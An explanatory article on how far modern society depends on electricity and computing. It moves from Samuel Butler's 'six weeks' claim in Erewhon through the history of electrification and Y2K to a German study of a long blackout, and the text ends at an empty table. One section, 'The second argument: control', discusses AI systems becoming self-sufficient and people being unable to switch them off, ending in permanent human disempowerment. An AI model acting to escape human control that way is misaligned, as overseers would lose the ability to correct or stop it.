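# Human dependence on machines and digital infrastructure, and whether civilisation could survive weeks without them

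## The claim and what it says

People depend on electrical machines and computer networks for water, food, medicine, money and communication. In *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about an imaginary country, the English novelist Samuel Butler gave an early and extreme estimate of how long humanity could last without machines. A learned author in the novel supposes that every machine vanishes at once, and counts almost everything as a machine, including knives, levers and clothing, so people are left with only their bare bodies. They also lose all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanical laws, so they cannot make new machines. Humanity would then "become extinct in six weeks", and although "a few miserable individuals might linger", within a year or two they would be worse than monkeys.

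The character who makes this prediction is a professor of "hypothetics", the main subject at Erewhon's Colleges of Unreason. In the ninth chapter the narrator, a traveller from England, learns that about four hundred years earlier the Erewhonians had machinery far more advanced than Europe's. Then the professor wrote a book to prove that machines would supplant the human race, and it convinced the country. The Erewhonians destroyed all machinery that had not been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they reached after a series of compromises, and outlawed further invention. The narrator later translates parts of the book, including the six-weeks passage.

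The professor concludes from this that people should destroy only the machines they can spare, because they would die without any, but must destroy those so that their servants do not become their masters.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of this. Some reviewers read the machine chapters as an attempt to ridicule Charles Darwin. Butler denied this in a preface of June 1872 and hinted that his real target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he declined to name. In a letter to Darwin, he identified it as Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a work of theology. Samuel Butler gives no calculation of food stocks or death rates to support the six-week figure, and it should not be read as a forecast.

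The idea goes back to a letter that Butler wrote as a young man in New Zealand. The *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed it on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, in which usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. Butler expanded it for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel.

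In the letter, Butler asked what machines would lose without people. He wrote, "Each race is dependent upon the other". He argued that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be as badly off or worse if mankind ceased to exist. The letter contains no six-week figure.

### The narrower modern claim

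Some modern writers still apply the claim to all technology. In an excerpt from *What Technology Wants* posted on the website Cool Tools in 2010, the technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote that if "every last knife and spear" disappeared from the planet, the human species would not last more than a few months. Kelly argues that cooking shrank human teeth and other inventions changed human bodies in other ways, so people can no longer live as animals without tools.

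That may well be right, but the claim people now make about power grids and computing is much narrower. It concerns losing electricity, or only computers, while people keep their spears, knives, clothes, books, animals, crops in the field and everything they know. In the severe version, which researchers call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, electricity and the industry that needs it fail across much of the world for months or longer. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* models the effect of such a loss on crop yields, starting from a worldwide grid disruption that stops most industry and machinery. *No Place to Hide?* puts the scale at anything from a continent to the whole globe and names a prolonged blackout as the most likely route to such a loss. The much-repeated claim that a long blackout would kill 90 percent of Americans is also of this narrower kind.

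Three terms help show how far apart the old and new versions are. Reserve time is how long stocks, batteries or fuel can meet people's minimum need after supply stops. Repair time is how long it takes to restore enough supply to meet that need. A fallback is a slower or manual way of providing the service in the meantime. Suppose a town's water tower holds two days' supply and its pumps will take five days to repair. The gap, which is repair time minus reserve time, is three days, during which the town needs a fallback such as tanker lorries or hand pumps. If the fallback delivers less than the minimum, people start to go short on the third day.

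Butler's professor imagines the machine-made food destroyed, which leaves almost no reserve, the tools destroyed, which removes the fallbacks, and mechanical knowledge erased, which makes the repair time endless. In a real blackout, the reserves, fallbacks and repair time differ from one town to the next. The professor's six weeks is how long people take to die after a permanent loss, whereas in the modern claim the outage itself lasts for weeks, and the open question is what state people are in when the power returns.

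### Three kinds of loss

Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, so a knife could count as a machine. Today, "machine" usually means equipment driven by fuel or electricity. Electromechanical systems, such as pumps, lifts and old telephone exchanges, use electricity to drive or control moving parts. Digital infrastructure means the computers, data centres, cables, satellites and software on which other services run.

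Critical infrastructure is a looser term. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) notes that writers often use it interchangeably with "infrastructure systems" and "lifelines", although the three differ. *Network resilience* (2020) counts power grids, gas and petroleum, telecommunications, banking, transport, water distribution and emergency management as critical infrastructure, and calls the internet one of the fastest-growing examples. It also discusses traffic congestion, which it says costs Americans $166 billion a year. That scope is too wide for a question about survival, since congestion wastes time and money but losing the water supply can kill. The useful definition here covers only systems whose failure quickly endangers life or public order: power, water, fuel, hospitals, payments and a few others.

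Claims about "losing the machines" can refer to any of three losses. The table sets them beside Butler's.

| What goes | What stops | What people still have |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | Data centres, networks, software and the services that run on them | Electric power, though perhaps less reliable; motors, pumps and engines that work without computers |
| Electricity | Everything the grid powers, and computing too once batteries and generator fuel run out | Engines while fuel lasts, hand tools, animals, stored food, books |
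| All powered machinery | Every engine, motor and vehicle as well | Hand tools, clothes, animals, books and knowledge |
| Butler's total loss | Everything people have ever made | Their bodies |

The first two are easy to confuse because a loss of electricity soon causes a loss of computing. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) studies what goes offline when a power grid fails, by comparing data on the world's grids with data on internet routers, the exchange points where networks meet, and the root servers of the internet's address system. It describes the global internet's dependence on power as poorly understood.

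A computer failure does not cut off electricity as directly as a blackout stops computers. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) distinguishes a "lost" grid, which is blacked out, from a "weakened" one, in which no power plant, transformer or line has failed but computer trouble limits what operators can do. They may have to run the grid by hand, and it performs less well, but electricity still flows. Claims about losing computers therefore need evidence other than studies of blackouts.

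### Three outcomes

"We would not survive" is just as vague. It can mean that a large share of the population would die, that civilisation would collapse, or that the human species would end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is about artificial intelligence, but its distinctions apply to any catastrophe. Extinction means that no human is left alive, so a disaster that killed billions would not qualify if anyone survived. The paper also argues that global disruption does not by itself imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not by itself imply extinction. Each step needs its own mechanism, partly because human populations are scattered and some rely on infrastructure far less than others.

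By that standard, the six-weeks sentence contradicts itself, because humanity is not extinct after six weeks if a few miserable individuals linger for a year or two. The professor describes mass death and the end of civilisation at six weeks, with extinction perhaps to follow.

Collapse is the hardest of the three to define. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as a large and lasting decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain the present global civilisation, and they choose not to set a numerical threshold. University College Cork's *What is societal collapse?* contrasts definitions based on political fragmentation with its own, which is based on a society's capacity to meet basic needs. A society can meet one definition but not the other, because people do not always eat worse when a hierarchy disappears. Scholars still disagree about whether to call the end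 of the classic Maya period, between 900 and 1000 CE, a collapse.

The second approach fits a question about power and water better. Collapse then means the loss of the institutions, trade and industry that support a large population, with survivors remaining. On this definition, a government could fall without a collapse if food and water still reached people. A country could also suffer mass deaths and still keep the institutions it needs to rebuild.

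### The first argument: survival

With those terms in place, the modern claim comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Vital supplies depend on electrical machines and computers.
2. Reserves and fallbacks run out within days or weeks.
3. A loss could be worldwide and outlast them.

Therefore civilisation would not survive weeks of such a loss.

Campaigners for better-protected infrastructure often start from the first premise. EIS Council's *The hidden web of critical infrastructure* states it in general form: modern civilisation rests on a "fragile and interwoven network" of electricity, water, transport, communications, healthcare, finance and food supply, in which each service needs others to function. The premise is about dependence, which is narrower than use. People use electricity for many things they could give up tomorrow, such as electric toothbrushes. They depend on it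 only where its loss would do serious harm and no substitute is available in time, as may be the case for a city's water pumps.

Links between services also matter because they allow cascades, in which one system fails because another that it depends on has failed. The *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* reports that in many countries, damage to one component has disrupted several systems and regions.

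The second premise, about reserve time, has to hold for the supplies that keep people alive. If banks closed for a month but water and food still reached people, the premise would have failed where it matters most. It also has to hold after people adapt. They can ration, share, move, dig wells and eat food normally fed to livestock, and each of these stretches the reserve or adds a fallback.

The third premise contains two claims, that the loss could be worldwide and that it could be lasting. A region in trouble usually gets help from outside, but no outside help would be available in a worldwide loss. The loss must also last longer than the reserves, which depends partly on how long the grid takes to repair. After a total shutdown, operators need a black start, in which they restart the grid from the few plants that can start without outside electricity, then bring the others back step by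 step. The premise is only that such a loss *could* happen, so someone can accept the whole argument and still think the event very unlikely.

The conclusion concerns collapse, one of the three outcomes. Mass death would probably come with it, but the argument needs further premises to establish how many people would die, and extinction would take much more than that.

### The second argument: control

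The other argument is about power over people, and it too begins in the 1863 letter. Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, without exceptions. If readers objected that this was impossible in the present state of human affairs, he replied, the objection itself proved "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest". In modern terms the argument runs:

4. Whoever cannot do without another is in its power.
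5. Machines need people less and less.

Therefore people could not switch the machines off.

Premise 4 needs the first argument, which gives a reason to think that people cannot do without machines. On its own, the premise also puts machines in people's power for as long as they need people to build, fuel and repair them. Butler saw this in 1863 and found it reassuring. He supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. Until machines could reproduce by themselves, he wrote, they would rely on man even for the survival of their kind.

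Premise 5 undermines this reassurance. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) build a mathematical model based on Butler's remark about kindness. In the model, people restore AI systems after breakdowns and can favour the systems that have helped them. Lo and Zhao point out that the dependence Butler relied on may weaken or disappear as AI systems learn to maintain and copy themselves with less human help. The far end of that process is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems, together with the factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could keep running and multiplying if all humans died.

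"Could not switch off" has two meanings. People might be physically unable to switch the machines off, because they are too widespread or too well defended. Or people might be able to do it at any time, but only by cutting off their own water and food. Butler's reply to the objectors relies on the second meaning, and Sienicki and Sienicki also list human dependence among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough. If either condition became permanent, it could lead to permanent disempowerment, which they distinguish from both collapse and extinction. People would stay alive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over the direction of civilisation.

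The word "machines" also changes meaning between the two arguments. In the first it mostly means pumps, transformers and the computers that run payments and deliveries, while in premise 5 it mostly means AI. A society might need its pumps to survive but not its AI systems, so anyone who joins the two arguments has to show that the machines people cannot survive without are the same ones they would want to switch off.

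## How the dependence grew from the 1860s to today

When Butler's letter appeared in 1863, the telegraph was the only electrical machine in wide public use, and few people would have died without it. Steam engines mattered far more. They drained mines, drove mills, pulled trains and pumped water in the larger towns, which had once managed with rivers, wells and horses but now needed a steady supply of coal. The telegraph still displaced older methods quickly. The Pony Express, which carried mail across the American West on horseback, announced its closure in October 1861, two days after workers completed the first telegraph line across the continent.

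### What the 1859 storm disturbed

By then solar storms had interrupted the telegraph several times, most severely in 1859. A solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long wires, and in 1859 the only long wires were telegraph lines. George B. Prescott collected operators' reports in *History, Theory and Practice of the Electric Telegraph* (1860). On the night of 28 August, lines across the northern United States and Canada were useless for business. Skilled operators between Quebec and Father's Point worked from eight in the evening until one in the morning to get through about four hundred words of a steamship's news, then gave up and closed the line.

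A second disturbance came on 2 September. At Boston the stray current sometimes cancelled the current from the batteries and sometimes overpowered it, and no messages could get through until half past eight. The Boston and Portland operators then agreed to disconnect their batteries, and they ran the line on the storm's current alone for more than two hours. The Portland operator found the signal better than before. In Philadelphia the wires were working normally by nine o'clock. Some operators elsewhere received electric shocks, and sparks set paper alight, according to *Independent astronomer records massive solar storm in 1859*, an article by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

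The 1859 solar storm, the most famous on record, delayed news and private messages for some hours. Global Issues' *UN leads call to prepare ‘for when digital systems fail’* (2026) calls it the nineteenth-century equivalent of an internet outage. That describes the fault fairly but is misleading about the stakes, because a Bostonian cut off from the telegraph had the same water, food and heating as the day before. Today long wires carry the power for water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals, and cables carry phone calls, card payments and the orders that restock shops. Operators also couldn't run a city's pumps on stray current from a storm, as telegraph operators ran their lines after unhooking the batteries.

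### From street lighting to cloud computing

Public electricity supply began in the early 1880s. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York opened in September 1882 and at first lit lamps for fewer than a hundred customers, who could go back to gas, oil or candles. By 1900 the world generated about 66.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, according to Visualizing Energy's *World electricity generation since 1900*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, so this was roughly 40 kilowatt-hours per person, about what a modern refrigerator uses in a month or two.

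People then began to use electricity for different things. *The rise and stall of world electricity efficiency* (Pinto, Henriques and colleagues, 2023) estimates how the world divided its electricity among tasks from 1900 to 2017. In 1900, transport took 27.7 percent, much of it for electric trams. By 2017, cars had replaced most trams and transport took 1.7 percent. Cooling rose from under 3 percent to over 15 percent, and communication and electronics from under 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. These shares are rough, because for most countries the researchers used American figures for how homes and shops use power. But the mix clearly shifted from lamps and trams, which had obvious substitutes, towards refrigerators and computers, which have fewer.

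Electric pumps are the most important case for survival. Electric motors gradually replaced steam engines at waterworks during the first half of the twentieth century because they were cheaper and needed no stokers. But a steam waterworks had a reserve of coal in its yard, while an electric one needs a continuous supply of power unless it has its own generator. Farmers also began using electric pumps to raise groundwater from depths that no hand pump or ox could reach. India has enough of these pumps to affect national power demand. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* lists reduced farm pumping among the reasons India's electricity consumption rose by only 1.4 percent in 2025, when the monsoon came early and brought heavy rain.

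Mechanical refrigeration replaced the natural ice that merchants cut from frozen lakes, packed in sawdust and sold to households through the summer. Before then, people also salted, smoked or canned much of the food they wanted to keep. In 1882 the sailing ship *Dunedin* used a steam-driven cooling plant to carry frozen meat from New Zealand to London. Electric refrigerators replaced household iceboxes several decades later. People in cities could then eat fresh food from far away, provided that every warehouse, lorry and shop cabinet along the route stayed cold.

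The telephone is a clearer case of machines taking over from people. At first, an operator connected each call by plugging a cord into a board. In 1891 Almon Strowger patented an electromechanical switch that let callers make the connection themselves, and the first public exchange to use it opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. The last hand-cranked exchange in the United States, at Bryant Pond in Maine, closed in 1983. Each of its telephones had a crank that generated the current to ring the operator.

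Before synthetic fertiliser, farmers relied on manure, crop rotation and imported deposits such as Chilean nitrate. In 1913 the German company BASF opened the first large ammonia plant, at Oppau. It used the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen under high pressure. Synthetic fertiliser now supports a large part of the world's food supply, and making it requires factories that run around the clock.

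Until the 1960s, grid controllers mostly watched dials and telephoned instructions to power stations. Utilities then began to install digital computers that gathered readings from distant substations and helped controllers decide which plants to run. Pipeline companies did the same for valves and compressors, and withdrew staff from remote stations. The grid, which already powered computers, now relied on them to some extent.

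Cheap data also changed how companies kept stock. Toyota developed just-in-time production in the decades after the Second World War, with parts arriving shortly before workers needed them, and Western manufacturers copied it in the 1980s. Retailers followed, using barcode scanners to order goods as customers bought them, and frequent deliveries replaced full back rooms.

Timekeeping then moved to satellites. The American GPS satellites, which reached full operation in 1995, broadcast time from atomic clocks as well as position. Mobile networks use the signal to coordinate their masts, some grid sensors use it to compare readings taken hundreds of kilometres apart, and financial firms use it to timestamp transactions. Because the signal is free and extremely accurate, users had little reason to pay for another source of time.

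The internet opened to the general public in the 1990s, and in 2006 Amazon started renting out computing power in its data centres, a service now called cloud computing. Many organisations have since closed their server rooms. They gained better equipment and staff than they could have afforded on their own, but they now need a working connection to data centres that another company runs.

### 1870, 1970 and 2025 compared

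| | About 1870 | 1970 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 1.3 billion | 3.6 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Share in towns and cities | about 9% | about 37% | 58% |
| Electricity generated per year | no public supply | 4,900 TWh | 32,202 TWh |
| Electricity per person per year | none | about 1,400 kWh | about 3,900 kWh |
| Share of people online | none | almost none | about 75% |

The urban shares are the least certain. The best available basis for an 1870 figure is a pair of estimates reproduced by the United Nations (1976), of about 75 million people in settlements of 5,000 or more in 1850 and about 219 million in 1900. Steady growth between those dates would give about 115 million in 1870. For 1970, the World Bank series on IndexMundi's *World* page gives 1.345 billion urban residents, counted by each country's own definition. Under national definitions, the urban share in 2025 is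 58 percent. In *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (UN DESA, 2025), however, the UN's population division prefers a uniform definition, under which 45 percent of people live in cities, 36 percent in towns and 19 percent in rural areas.

The 1970 population and electricity figures come from Krymm's *The World Energy Context*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 2025 total comes from a Trinidad and Tobago Guardian report of figures from the Energy Institute, an industry body. The online share comes from *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, which counted 6 billion internet users.

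World population grew about sixfold between 1870 and 2025, while the number of people in towns and cities grew about fortyfold, to nearly 4.8 billion. Most of the growth in electricity generation came after 1970, when the world already had more than twice as many people as in 1870. Generation per person has almost tripled since then. These figures measure use rather than dependence, which is harder to measure.

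### Why it is hard to go back

People would find it difficult to return to older methods in an emergency, because machines have replaced those methods rather than just adding to them. Populations and cities have grown to the size that machines can support, which raises the minimum need. Fallbacks have disappeared as owners scrapped old equipment and manual skills lapsed, and smaller stocks have shortened reserve time.

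London grew from 861,000 people in 1800 to 7.4 million in 1914, according to Zinkina, Ilyin and Korotayev's *The Nineteenth-Century Urbanization Transition in the First World*. Over the same period, public water systems replaced private wells in the industrial cities, and by the eve of the First World War 93 percent of London's houses had running water. The old wells could not have supplied the larger city, even if they had been clean. Many cities have also built over fields that might have helped to feed them. UN DESA estimates that about 60 percent of the land converted to urban use since 1970 was productive farmland.

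Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters, is an example of old equipment being scrapped once it no longer seemed worth the expense. It gave ships and aircraft their position, and its signals could also provide accurate time. With GPS well established, the US Coast Guard switched off its American stations in 2010 and later demolished towers. The decision soon looked doubtful, and in 2018 Congress passed a law calling for a new land-based backup for satellite timing.

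Farm animals are an older and larger example. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million in 1960, after tractors took over. In the previous section's comparison of losses, people who lose their powered machinery keep their animals, but most of those animals cannot pull a plough. Breeding replacements would take years, and people would also have to make harnesses.

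People can lose a skill even when they still have the equipment for it. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which uses the sun and stars to find a ship's position, from the formal curriculum in the late 1990s because GPS had made it seem obsolete. It restored the teaching in 2015, amid worries that an enemy might attack or jam GPS. The navy could do so because experienced navigators and good textbooks still existed. Reviving a trade after its last practitioners had died would be much harder, especially during an emergency.

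Evidence that stocks shrank with the move to "just-in-time" delivery is mixed. According to the US Census Bureau, American businesses held goods worth about 1.5 months of sales in 1992 and about 1.3 months in the mid-2000s, a modest fall. That average includes goods such as sofas and cars, so it is a poor guide to stocks of food or medicine. Some government reserves, which are more relevant to survival, shrank far more. Sweden ran down its Cold War emergency food stores in the 1990s and early 2000s, and in 2024 its government announced funding to start rebuilding them. Neighbouring Finland kept its grain reserve throughout, enough for at least six months. Both countries had similar technology and access to the same markets, so computers and fast deliveries made it possible to do without the stores but did not force either country to.

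Of the four, city growth is the hardest to undo, because no government can quickly move several billion people back within walking distance of their food and water. The other three could be undone within a few years if governments were willing to pay to build transmitters, refill warehouses and retrain staff.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem prompted the first attempt at a worldwide audit of digital dependence. Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers expected errors in billing, pensions and stock control, and feared that chips embedded in pumps, valves and power stations might stop working. During the late 1990s, companies and governments listed the computers they relied on, tested them with later dates, repaired or replaced what failed, and asked their suppliers to do the same.

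Governments coordinated some of this work. Officials from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which had World Bank funding, helped them share their findings. In North America, the electricity industry's reliability council tracked utilities' checks. In April 1999 it also organised a drill to test fallbacks, in which utilities practised operating without some of their voice and data communications.

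The US Department of Commerce estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. The consultancy Gartner forecast a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion. That range is often quoted, but Gartner produced it before most of the bills had come in. Some of the money also bought new systems that companies would soon have needed anyway.

The year 2000 computer bug caused some failures, but no large population lost power or water. In the last days of 1999, thousands of card terminals that the bank HSBC had supplied to British shops stopped processing payments. The Pentagon could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Japan, radiation-monitoring equipment failed at a nuclear site, without affecting the reactor. The most serious known harm came from a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of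 them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the error until May 2000.

Experts still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was wasted, pointing to countries and small businesses that did little and had few problems. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the repairs, has replied that the danger was real and that the New Year passed quietly because of that work. Countries that started late could install software that manufacturers had already corrected at other customers' expense, and many of them had fewer computers to fix.

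That last point makes the late starters a poor test of what would have happened if nobody had acted. They are better evidence about embedded chips, which caused far less trouble than engineers had feared, even where little checking was done. Without repairs, there would probably have been a great many administrative failures, some of them harmful, and far fewer failures of physical machinery. The episode cannot show what a sudden loss of computing would do, because everyone knew the date years in advance and the computers used for the repairs were working.

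### What people no longer depend on

The older methods had their own dangers. In the 1860s, Finns depended on the local harvest, and the country had only one short railway. Bad weather ruined the harvest of 1867, winter ice hindered shipments of relief grain, and replacement food did not arrive in time. The famine of 1866 to 1868 killed roughly 8 percent of the population.

Railways weakened that dependence elsewhere. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson's *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?* (2010) compares districts in colonial India before and after the railway reached them. Poor rains raised the death rate much less once a district had a line, because grain could come in from places with better rains. Electric pumps protect farmers by giving them water in dry years. Farmers need less pumped water when it rains more, so India's pumping dropped during the wet summer of 2025.

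City water supplies also made people safer in ordinary times. Zinkina and colleagues report that in the industrial towns of Lancashire and Cheshire, 198 of every 1,000 children died before their first birthday for much of the nineteenth century, about twice the rural rate. They say piped water and sewers played a crucial part in the later decline in urban deaths. A city that kept drinking from its wells as a precaution against pump failure would have had more deaths every year.

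Large networks also make people less dependent on any single supplier. A town on a national grid can draw on hundreds of other power stations when its own breaks down, and a shop that can order from several countries can still get stock when one supplier fails. People have mostly exchanged frequent local shortages for a small chance of a much wider one. Whether this has left them better off depends on how likely the wider failure is and how long it would last. The record since 1870 suggests that it has, since the population has grown sixfold and people live much longer, but no worldwide failure has yet tested these networks.

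### Data centres and AI

The newest large users of electricity are data centres, which house the computers that run cloud services and AI. They used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in 2026. Use by AI-focused centres rose by 50 percent. The world consumed 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7 percent of the total.

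These numbers are less certain than they look. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reported that the Energy Institute put data centres' electricity use at 788 TWh, over 60 percent higher than the IEA's figure. The IEA has asked technology companies to disclose their consumption more systematically. It projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world electricity demand.

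The IEA found that data centres accounted for 70 TWh of the worldwide increase of around 800 TWh in electricity use in 2025, but for about half of the increase in the United States. They also cluster in a few places, where they strain local grids. The IEA (2025) estimates that the largest one under construction in 2025 would use as much electricity as 2 million households. Demand from AI centres can also repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, and operators are installing batteries to smooth this out. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection.

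Data centres already support payments, communications and emergency services, and the IEA notes that attackers have targeted some of them in conflict zones. Their high power use does not prove that people depend on them, though. A data centre that generates videos may use far more power than one that handles hospital records, even though only the second would endanger anyone if it failed.

AI depends on electricity, and electricity companies have also begun to use AI. It helps them monitor transformers and other equipment for signs of trouble and get more capacity out of existing lines, which may prevent some outages. The IEA warns that AI also makes cyberattacks easier and more powerful, and that a more digital energy sector has more weak points. Adoption is still limited. Energy companies that answered an IEA survey most often blamed a lack of digital skills, and many also have fragmented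 data or equipment too old to connect. Much of the sector therefore probably still has its older control methods and staff who know how to use them.

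## What fails, and when, in a long blackout

Staff who know the older methods can keep a service running after the grid fails, but only while its stocks last. To put a number on this reserve time, let S be the stock, D the minimum that people need each day, and s the share of that minimum that fallbacks provide. The stock has to cover only the remaining share, 1 − s, which gives:

reserve time in days = S ÷ ((1 − s) × D)

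The service fails its users if repairs take longer than this. If fallbacks provide the whole minimum, s equals 1 and the stock does not shrink.

Suppose a town's water towers hold 250 litres per person, enough for two days of normal use at 125 litres a day. German planners allow 15 litres per person per day in an emergency, for drinking, cooking and basic hygiene. At that rate the water would last nearly 17 days. If wells provided 5 of those 15 litres, the towers would supply the other 10 and last 25 days.

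This works only if the water can flow to the taps by gravity. If the same amount sat in a reservoir below the town and the pumps had no generator, the taps would run dry almost at once. Everyone would also have to cut back immediately. If people used water normally for the first day because nobody had told them the blackout would be long, they would use half the stock, and the rest would last just over eight days. Leaking pipes or a large fire would shorten that further.

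Most services need several supplies at once and can run only until the first of them runs out. A hospital with two weeks of medicines but one day of diesel can light its operating theatres for only one day.

### A study for the German parliament

*What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), written for the German parliament's technology assessment office, gives the most detailed account of such reserves for a whole country. The committee that commissioned it knew of no earlier systematic analysis, and asked how a long blackout would affect vital services and whether the country's disaster management could cope.

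The blackout in the study covers several German states and lasts at least two weeks. The consultancy EBP analysed transport, banking, telecommunications and prisons for the study, and its summary, *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures*, puts the assumed length at about six weeks.

Petermann and colleagues studied laws, technical rules and reports on past outages, commissioned expert reports, and questioned operators and officials, some of whom refused to answer. From this material, rather than a simulation, they wrote a plausible course of events for each service, usually divided into the first two hours, the next six, the rest of the first day and the rest of the week. They present each as one of several possibilities and warn that some of the results are very uncertain.

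The study covers 8 to 10 days at most, apart from brief looks at the second week. The stated reason is that by then the failures have added up to a catastrophe, so there is little point in continuing. The study is therefore good evidence about the order in which services fail, but much weaker evidence about a country's condition after a month.

### The first day

Telephones fail first. Cordless handsets and internet routers run on mains electricity and stop at once. Around 2010, many German households still had telephones powered through the line, which would work until the batteries at the local exchange ran down. Mobile phones have their own batteries, but the masts' backup power would last no longer than the local exchanges', and a rush of callers would overload many masts within minutes. Larger exchanges further up the network had generators that could run for a day or more, but callers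 could no longer reach them. Calls to 112, the emergency number, would also fail.

Battery and car radios would become the main source of news, because public broadcasters have emergency studios. The emergency services would also have trouble talking to each other. When the study appeared, they were replacing their analogue radio network with a digital one. The digital base stations had batteries for only two hours, compared with four to eight hours at the analogue relay stations.

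Electric trains stop where they are, some in tunnels or on bridges, and block the line for diesel trains. Train drivers' radios were required to last only an hour on standby, or 15 minutes of talking. In cities, traffic lights go out, accidents increase, and jams hold up ambulances and fire engines. Motorways keep working, apart from some tunnels, but petrol stations cannot pump fuel, so private traffic falls sharply after the first 24 hours.

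In the study's account, most people at first expect the power back within hours, put off their shopping and go home. That is reasonable in a country where the average customer lost power for less than 20 minutes a year, but it means households use water, phone batteries and petrol at close to the normal rate on the day when saving them would help most.

### The first week

Germany would have enough fuel. The law requires large reserves, held mostly in above-ground tanks that can fill lorries by gravity, and refineries could generate up to 90 percent of the electricity they need. Getting diesel from the depots to generators would be harder, because hospitals, waterworks, farms and phone masts would all need it at the same time and few of their operators could phone to request it. The economics ministry must also issue an order before anyone can release the reserves. Petermann and colleagues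 regard prompt fuel deliveries as critical to how everything else develops.

Water has no substitute, and waterworks need electricity at nearly every stage to pump water from the ground, push it through treatment and keep up the pressure in the pipes. As pressure falls, the upper floors of tall buildings lose water first, because each bar of pressure lifts water only about ten metres. Many waterworks had generators, and engineers thought it quite feasible to run a plant at 30 to 60 percent of normal output, though people might then have to boil or disinfect the water.

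The two-day water tower in the example was generous. German technical rules called for at least one day's supply, but how full a tank is depends on when the power fails, and on average suppliers' reserves would last less than a day. Enough water for half a day's normal use would last about four days if each person used 15 litres a day.

Germany also has about 5,200 emergency wells, separate from the public pipes, which the federal government built to supply people in war or disaster. Each can typically pump 6,000 litres an hour for 15 hours a day, enough to give 6,000 people 15 litres a day each. At that rate, the wells together could supply about 31 million people, a little over a third of the population. The true capacity is higher, because many wells pump more than three times as fast. Many of the smaller wells have hand pumps, while others need an engine or a generator. People would have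 to carry the water home, which would be hard for anyone old, ill or living on a high floor.

Sewers need water too. Engineers design them for 130 to 150 litres per person per day, and with much less than that, waste settles in the pipes and blocks them. Many of the pumps that lift sewage uphill had no backup power. Fifteen litres a day, which may keep a person alive and fairly clean, is too little to keep a city's toilets working. So after a week or two, the minimum people need includes dry toilets or another way to remove waste.

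Shops run out of food long before their suppliers do. They keep little stock in their back rooms, so their shelves empty within two to five days. Their suppliers' warehouses hold on average about 22 days of frozen food and 18 days of dry and tinned goods at the normal rate of sale. But the frozen food needs power within about a day, some warehouse shelves are 30 metres high and hard to reach without power, and delivery drivers need fuel. The government can release its grain reserve, but someone has to mill the grain and bake the bread. Few food processors had generators, although many mills got part of their electricity from their own water turbines.

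In a small 2006 survey in Germany's Münsterland region, about a third of households said their food would last two days or less, and only 5 percent said it would last more than eight. Much of the food Germans store, such as pasta, flour and rice, is hard to eat without a way to cook it.

Livestock would suffer sooner than people. Pigs and poultry live in closed sheds that need electric ventilation, and the farms' generators had fuel for about a day. Newly hatched chicks die within minutes without heating. Dairy cows that miss a milking can develop udder infections, and farmers cannot switch to milking hundreds of cows by hand, because it takes strength and practice. Beef cattle cope far better and can stand severe cold if they have dry, insulated bedding.

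Health care would begin to fail within the first 24 hours. Hospital generators supplied only 5 to 10 percent of normal power, enough for emergency operations, ventilators, blood storage and some lifts, but not for scanners, the canteen or the records office. Most family doctors and pharmacies had no generator at all, and in winter doctors' surgeries would soon be too cold to use. Nursing homes and dialysis centres would send their patients to hospitals that were already sending people home. Between 60,000 and 80,000 Germans needed dialysis, and people with complete kidney failure survive only days or weeks without it. Insulin would also become scarce. Without outside help, medical care across the region would probably collapse by the end of the first week.

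Payments between banks continue throughout, and the Frankfurt stock exchange opens as usual on the second day, but cash machines and card terminals stop working. Larger banks pay out cash over the counter for a few days, until deliveries of notes fail and frightened staff stay at home. Some suppliers then stop delivering to shops because they doubt that the shops can pay, which makes the food shortage worse.

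Petermann and colleagues expect both aggression and a good deal of mutual help. They do not predict general panic, and they call many of the usual assumptions about antisocial or helpless crowds dubious.

### How long the reserves lasted

The figures below describe Germany between about 2005 and 2010. Several are estimates by operators or consultants, and the figures for phone masts vary widely between sources.

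| Service | Reserve | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
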